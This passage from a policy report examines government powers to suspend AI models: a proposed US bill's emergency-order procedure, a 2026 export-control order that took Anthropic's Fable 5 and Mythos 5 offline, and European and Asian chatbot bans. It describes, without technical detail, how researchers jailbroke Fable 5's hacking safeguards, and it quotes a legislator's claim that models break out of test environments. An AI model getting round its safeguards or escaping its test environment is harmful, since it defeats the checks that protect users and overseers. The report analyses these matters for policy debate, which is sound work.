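1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can issue one on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, and must explain why in writing. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
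2. **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding, with facts and reasons, and apply any relevant testing methods that the department has published. The order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A developer that asks on the day it receives the order should have a decision by day 30. The provisional order lapses on day 37 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which could keep the model off the market until day 127 without renewal.

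At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must share the information behind it. The bill does not define the phrase, but in US government contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well short of proof. The Secretary who switched off the model, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also runs the hearing.

A court could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

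Disobeying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $450 million over the full 45 days, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer keep the model in use, which could include a cloud company.

An order would cover any version made by changing the named model's weights, unless the Secretary specified otherwise. That would include a version retrained to remove the fault, so the developer could not release the repaired version until the Secretary had at least partly lifted the order. The order would not automatically cover earlier versions, so the developer could roll back to the previous model unless the Secretary had named that one too.

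The July text also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it allows the Under Secretary to raise that threshold but not to lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so dangerous models could increasingly fall below the threshold.

Its most unusual clause would bar any federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If the clause had been law in June 2026, and if that kind of risk was a substantial reason for the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government could not have relied on export control law alone, and Anthropic would have received written reasons and an expiration date for the order.

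### Whether federal law would replace state law

The July text would also have barred states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also have combined a power to block models with limits on state laws.

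Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups objected to that trade in a letter to Senate leaders, asking Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Under any of them, a state could pass its own shutdown power, and a developer might have to satisfy two governments before switching a model back on.

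### Fast orders or hearings first

Supporters of fast powers cite the companies' record. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argued that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she called for "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, so that safety "never depends on a company's promise". The sponsors also promise due process. In the supporters' view, a hearing before an order gives a dangerous model more time to do harm and gives the company time to argue about evidence that only the company has.

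People who prefer more procedure worry that the government will judge badly. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He wants the government to rely on competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. If danger is that hard to measure, an official acting alone and in a hurry could easily be wrong. A Commerce Secretary is also a political appointee and might be tempted to punish a company for reasons other than safety.

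Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, The Next Web reported in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic lost two models to a government order in June, which gives it an obvious interest in the question, but the same experience could also give a company good reasons to want a judge involved.

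A government deciding whether to suspend a model before a hearing or wait for one has to weigh the expected harm from leaving the model running against the harm from suspending it, as a developer does. A small daily chance of a catastrophe can justify suspending the model before a hearing, but officials who had received a warning only a day earlier could not tell whether the chance was large enough.

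That uncertainty is a reason to require stronger proof for longer orders, as the July FRONTIER Act does. A wrong order does limited damage if it lasts a week but could ruin a company if it lasts for months. However, 45 days is a long time to keep a model off the market on a preliminary determination with almost no access to a judge. A court could hold a short hearing within a week while the model stayed off the market, which would barely slow the government.

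Requiring a hearing before an order would make no difference for many faults, because a developer that agrees there is a problem can act within hours without an order. Government powers matter most when the developer disagrees, but in those cases the company will usually know far more about the model than the officials do. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would help to close that gap, but probably not soon, because most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law.

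## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order targeted foreign nationals because the department issued it under export control law, which governs what people in the United States may send or disclose to foreigners. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days, and it stayed off for about 18 days.

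### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend software. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept the general public from using those abilities.

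In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually. It kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

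Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 do some security work that its safeguards normally block. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and also hosts its models, and The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* describes this double role as awkward. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the finding reached the government more or less by chance. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

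The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic cut off both models that evening and left its other models running.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. |
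| 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the jailbreak. |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic switches off both models that evening. |
| 13 June | David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gives the administration's side on X. |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter. |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government. |
| 26 June | Commerce allows more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again. |
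| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide. |

### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, so if Anthropic had blocked foreign addresses, it would have shut out an American in Paris and let in a French student in Boston, whom the order covered.

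Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Even a very good check would have left the company exposed to the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened for failing to comply. If 100 million of those people were foreign nationals, a check that stopped 99% of them would still have let a million through.

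Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so Anthropic knows the company but not the person typing. Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, is an American business in San Jose. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company's developers include Canadians working from Canada. Mythos 5 had so few users that Anthropic knew every organisation with access, but large organisations employ foreign nationals too.

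Anthropic may have done more than the law required. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover use through a website or programming interface. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, mentions that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Still, Anthropic had only an hour and a half to decide whether to rely on a lenient reading of the letter, and it would have faced criminal penalties if that reading was wrong. With a deadline of a week, it could probably have kept some verified American customers connected.

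### The "is informed" letter and the deemed export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. For some items and destinations, a company needs a licence before it can export. BIS usually sets these requirements in public rules, but it can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. That requirement applies at once, without public consultation.

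Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. With Anthropic, it used one to restrict exports to every foreign person. Lutnick formally required a licence for any export of the two models rather than banning exports outright, but Anthropic had no licence, so it had to stop exporting them.

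The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the designs to India. The rule exempts US citizens and lawful permanent residents, but it covered many of Anthropic's researchers, including some the company might have needed to fix the fault.

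Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

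The military intelligence ground only weakly supports a worldwide order. Commerce could argue that the order should reach beyond the listed countries because someone in a friendly country might pass the model's answers to an unfriendly one. That argument seems much weaker for the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access.

Commerce could act quickly partly because few other people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

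### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Foreign users of either model sent text over the internet and got text back, while the model's weights stayed under Anthropic's control. Commerce had to treat this exchange as an export, which Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called an unprecedented use of the law.

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* what the government might be trying to control. Export law most clearly covers the weights, but a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

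Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the model's answers might count as exports too. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model wrote instructions for building controlled hacking software, those instructions could arguably be controlled technology, but a poem by the same model would not be. This argument would justify cutting off all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, so it depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

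The hardest claim to defend is that any use of the model is an export. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its rules, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that businesses have widely relied on these opinions, and that the opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

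Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published after the letter, is more sceptical. Its argument centres on the word "release". A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal it. A person chatting with Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

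Commerce could reply that people can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code with a lot of work, but the deemed export rule excludes object code anyway. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code an export, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 one either. This seems right under the existing rules, though the ease of distilling a model may still be a good reason for Congress to change them.

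The essay also rejects the theory about answers, at least as a defence of this letter. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention any kind of output or name the controlled items that such output might help someone make. Answers a model has not yet written are also only potentially accessible.

Other legal routes also have problems. An earlier rule put the weights of some models on the list of controlled technologies, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the law it would need here protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use a temporary category for newly controlled technologies and publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that other developers would at least know whether their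 models were likely to be covered.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block while the case continued. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. It called the harm to its business "existential", saying competitors were moving so fast that it could never recover the lost time.

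Anthropic did not join the suit. When The Next Web asked for comment, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership. It was already fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and negotiation was probably the quicker way to get its models back.

Fable 5 returned eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the real issue was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit ended without resolving that question or whether using a hosted model is an export. A government can easily avoid a ruling on an order by lifting it within a few weeks.

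### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and what happened before the letter. Sacks's account comes from his posts on X, which Rozenshtein and Tom's Hardware describe, and Anthropic's comes from its statements of 12 and 30 June.

| | Sacks and the administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak did | It got through the barrier between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". | It unlocked one kind of routine defensive work and no abilities unique to Mythos 5. |
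| What happened before the order | Officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. | The government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. |
| Why the order came | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety, so officials acted reluctantly. | The government misunderstood the finding, and its standard would stop nearly all new releases if it applied to everyone. |

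Anthropic does not address the alleged refusal in either of its statements. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also gives the administration's view that the company had failed to respond seriously. However, Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter arrived on Friday afternoon. If officials first raised the matter after that conversation, Anthropic had about a day to respond. That is very little time to train and test a new classifier, so in practice it would have had to withdraw the model. Anthropic might well have declined if it thought the finding trivial, and officials who thought it serious would have seen this as a refusal to act, so the two sides may be describing the same conversation.

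Anthropic published more evidence about the danger than the government did. Its own tests found that many weaker models, including its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned finding flaws but not writing such code, so the later account made the jailbreak sound slightly more serious.

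Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once advised on the international Wassenaar export control agreement, reached a similar conclusion after reading research that Anthropic gave her. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that Fable 5 first refused the researchers' request, and that they needed several manual steps to get anything useful. Moussouris regarded the result as the ordinary work of finding flaws, fixing them and checking the fixes.

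Anthropic's comparison is weak because a test on easy flaws can't measure how much of Fable 5's hidden ability a jailbreak unlocked. If Fable 5 and a much weaker model both find all ten flaws in such a test, they get the same score whether the jailbreak unlocked a little of that ability or all of it. A better test would use the same technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability to exploit flaws like these, but it did not describe a test of this kind.

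The government has published no technical evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has summarised their view fairly, the original safeguards are unlikely to have failed as badly as Sacks described. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is more convincing.

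The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already lacked many of Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) offers a possible reason. Officials had worried that Anthropic was giving Mythos to partners with close links to China, a concern that was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. Export law is much better suited to that problem than to a jailbreak, though it would not justify barring every foreigner.

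Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Lutnick made the suspicion hard to dispel by giving no technical reasons and singling out one company, but this does not show that he acted out of hostility.

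### The terms of return

Commerce did not publish conditions for lifting the order. Sacks had promised that the restriction would end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The two sides negotiated daily for two weeks.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Mythos 5 was the less guarded model, but it could return first because Commerce could choose who used it, whereas Fable 5 needed safeguards strong enough for anybody.

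On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X, which cited a new BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

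The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. If the increase were half a percentage point, a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would have one more wrongly blocked each day. Fable 5 tells the user about the block and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers it instead.

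The safety benefit of this arrangement looks small. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon. Someone who triggers the new classifier may therefore get much the same help from the older model, unless its safeguards stop the request. The classifier met the government's demand for a fix, but it removed little danger if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak.

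Anthropic also made promises about its future conduct. DW cites a letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters, that listed the commitments behind the decision. The first was to look proactively for security problems and deal with them. Steptoe, a law firm, summarises the others as coordinating future launches with the government and reporting malicious use.

Anthropic's own list is more detailed. The company promised that before releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards and assign technical staff to help test them. It would also notify the government of serious jailbreaks, share threat reports before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic also promised to work on a voluntary security standard for the industry, alongside its proposed scale for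 rating jailbreaks.

Most of these promises concern later models and would not make Fable 5 any safer. They are as much terms of a settlement between a company and a regulator as conditions for a safe return. They also set no measurable standard, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate, that another developer in the same position could aim for.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and said the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. It was still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

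### Objections from security experts and Congress

On 14 June, two days after the shutdown, security experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised it, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", SC Media reported. They also argued that the jailbreak had only enabled a security review of code, which defenders do every day and other models can do too.

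They also pointed out that attackers do not follow the rules that bind defenders. Under the order, a hospital's security team would lose Fable 5, while a criminal gang could keep using Kimi. Stamos feared the order would set a precedent that American models could not be used for defensive security research at all.

The signers' claim that these models are not uniquely good is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model. The signers also had an interest in keeping tools they use. Their case is much stronger for Fable 5 with its safeguards on, because it refused so much ordinary security work that security staff joked about it on launch day.

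In Congress, the criticism came from both parties and was mostly about procedure. Four members of the House asked Lutnick 12 questions in a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when the models could return. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

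Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but objected that this order lacked clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had motivated it. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily improve national security.

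Few of these critics opposed all government power over dangerous models. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had argued for such a power, along with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

### What later releases show about the precedent

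Ten days before the order, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Participation was voluntary, but the action against Anthropic made it harder to decline. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

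OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, it offered the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company considered the government's reviews of its model unsustainable. OpenAI limited this release without an export order, and it later delayed GPT-6 Astra too, again with no publicly known order.

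Anthropic's warning that the government's standard would halt nearly all new models has not come true. Besides OpenAI's releases, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so these releases would hardly have been possible if Commerce had treated every such jailbreak as grounds for an export order. Officials seem instead to have gained early access to models and some influence over when they are released. But "is informed" letters are private, and the public learned of this one only because Anthropic announced it, so there could be others.

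The order showed foreign governments that the US could cut off a friendly country as completely as a hostile one. Gizmodo reported that Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. French President Emmanuel Macron met Amodei and Sam Altman at the G7 summit that week to discuss Europe's future access to their models. No court has ruled on the legal theory behind the order, so Commerce could use the same method again.

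## National blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The US government stretched export law to cover Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Regulators in Europe and Asia have used privacy and online content laws to suspend chatbots within their borders. The models usually run on computers abroad, so a regulator has to persuade the company to turn away local users or block the service without the company's cooperation.

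| Case | Legal basis | What stopped, and who stopped it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU privacy law | The whole service; OpenAI blocked users in Italy | About four weeks |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | EU privacy law | New app downloads; DeepSeek took the app out of Italian stores, but its website kept working | No end date |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Korean privacy law | New app downloads; DeepSeek paused them on the regulator's advice | 72 days |
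| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Rules on prohibited online content | Access to Grok; the communications ministry blocked it | 22 days |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act | Access to Grok; the communications regulator restricted it | 12 days |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed people the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press. On 30 March its president signed an emergency order without the full board, which ratified it nine days later.

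The president relied on Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which allows an authority to limit or ban a company's handling of personal data. A chatbot has to handle what users type and their account details to answer questions, so in practice a ban on handling Italians' data prevents the company from serving them.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four complaints by the authority, known as the Garante. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training models on the data. It did not check ages, although its terms required users to be at least 13. ChatGPT also made false statements about people, which the Garante treated as inaccurate handling of their data. The order applied from the moment OpenAI received it, and the company itself blocked users in Italy.

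On 3 April OpenAI offered to talk, and two days later it met the Garante's board by video. On 11 April the Garante published nine conditions for ChatGPT's return. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists them in Italian and English. OpenAI had to meet seven before the Garante would suspend the ban. The other two, on age verification and an information campaign, could be met after the service resumed. The table combines two similar conditions on objecting to the use of data.

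| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to everyone, including people who do not use ChatGPT, how it trains on personal data | 30 April | Published an explanation in its privacy policy and help centre |
| Show users this notice before they register or return | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added forms for objections and opt-outs |
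| Correct false personal data in answers, or delete the data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, and kept researching correction |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask users' ages and turn away those too young | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a declaration |
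| Submit a plan for real age verification | 31 May, with use starting by 30 September | Listed options in May and chose a supplier in September |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed beforehand | 15 May | Arranged an interview and newspaper notices without agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante let ChatGPT return that day, 29 days after the emergency order. In its explanation, reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the regulator welcomed the new information and rights for users.

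Most of these conditions were easy to check. Anyone could check the website for a form, and the dates were hard to dispute. OpenAI also knew what it had to do and by when, whereas Anthropic did not in June 2026. But nearly all the conditions concerned notices, forms and legal grounds, so OpenAI could meet them without changing the model.

The condition on false personal data dealt most directly with the model's own behaviour, and OpenAI's response to it was weak. A language model has no single entry for each person that a company can correct, as it could in a database, and the same falsehood may come back when somebody words the question differently. The Garante had allowed for this by accepting deletion as an alternative to correction, but deleting somebody from the training data does not remove what a finished model has already learned. People could submit a request through OpenAI's form,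 but they had no assurance that the model would stop repeating the false statement.

The age check was also easy to defeat, because a child under 13 could pass it by entering an earlier year of birth. OpenAI turned away anyone who gave an age under 13, and let in users aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed.

### The conditions that came due after ChatGPT's return

The Garante had less success with the two later conditions. For the information campaign, OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in the newspaper *La Repubblica* and paid for notices there and in *La Stampa*. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it first. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages. In June the Garante replied that these plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended public. It also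 refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

In May, OpenAI listed several possible methods of age verification, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks. The Garante told it to choose, and in September OpenAI picked Yoti, a company that could check an identity document or estimate a user's age from a selfie. The estimates were off by 1.79 years on average, which is accurate enough to tell a child from an adult but not a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

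The Garante had reserved the right to step in again if OpenAI fell short. It could have reimposed the ban over the campaign, but cutting off every Italian user because of newspaper notices would have been hard to defend as proportionate. A regulator that lets a service return before the company has met all its conditions loses much of its bargaining power over the rest. Letting the service return early may still be right when the remaining conditions take months to meet and the danger is moderate.

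### What became of the fine

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Its findings included the failed 2023 campaign, the missing age checks, and OpenAI's failure to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante. According to ThePrint, OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period, which would put that revenue at a little over €750,000. OpenAI therefore probably cooperated quickly in 2023 less to protect its Italian sales than to keep other European regulators from copying the ban.

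On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the privacy authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. But Ireland's authority became OpenAI's lead regulator on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante formally notified the company of the charges. The judge ruled that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland.

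She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, because she first had to decide who could punish it. The 2023 ban was not at issue, since OpenAI had asked the court to annul only the fine and the campaign. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors".

Another emergency ban is still possible under the ruling. As the judge pointed out, Article 66 of the GDPR allows any national authority to take provisional measures for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. That is far longer than ChatGPT was offline in Italy in 2023. An Italian regulator therefore has a stronger legal basis for urgently suspending ChatGPT than for fining OpenAI after a long investigation.

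### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights for download, released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores.

On 30 January the Garante found that the app was no longer in the stores, but DeepSeek's website still opened in Italy and people with accounts could still log in. That day it ordered DeepSeek to stop handling the data of people in Italy, again under Article 58, but this time as a "definitive" limitation. The reasons in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) include a privacy policy available only in English, storage of data in China, the lack of a representative in the EU, and DeepSeek's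 failure to answer the main questions.

The Garante gave no conditions for DeepSeek's return. The company could have inferred several from the list of violations, such as appointing a representative and translating its privacy policy. But negotiating them would have meant conceding that the GDPR applied.

Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could still use it. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the violation, but it could not order them to block DeepSeek because Italian law allowed such orders against pirated football and illegal betting, but not in privacy cases. Longo also reported that the Garante was seeking help from the communications regulator, AGCOM, and considering an appeal to parliament.

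Italy's competition authority, AGCM, had opened a separate case over DeepSeek's poor warnings that its answers might be false. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, AGCM officials typed "how are you?" into DeepSeek and received a reply in Italian. Six days later, AGCM (2025) accepted the company's promises to display a permanent warning in Italian, translate its terms of use, and work on reducing false answers. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out. AGCM remarked that the translated terms would be the site's first customisation for any country.

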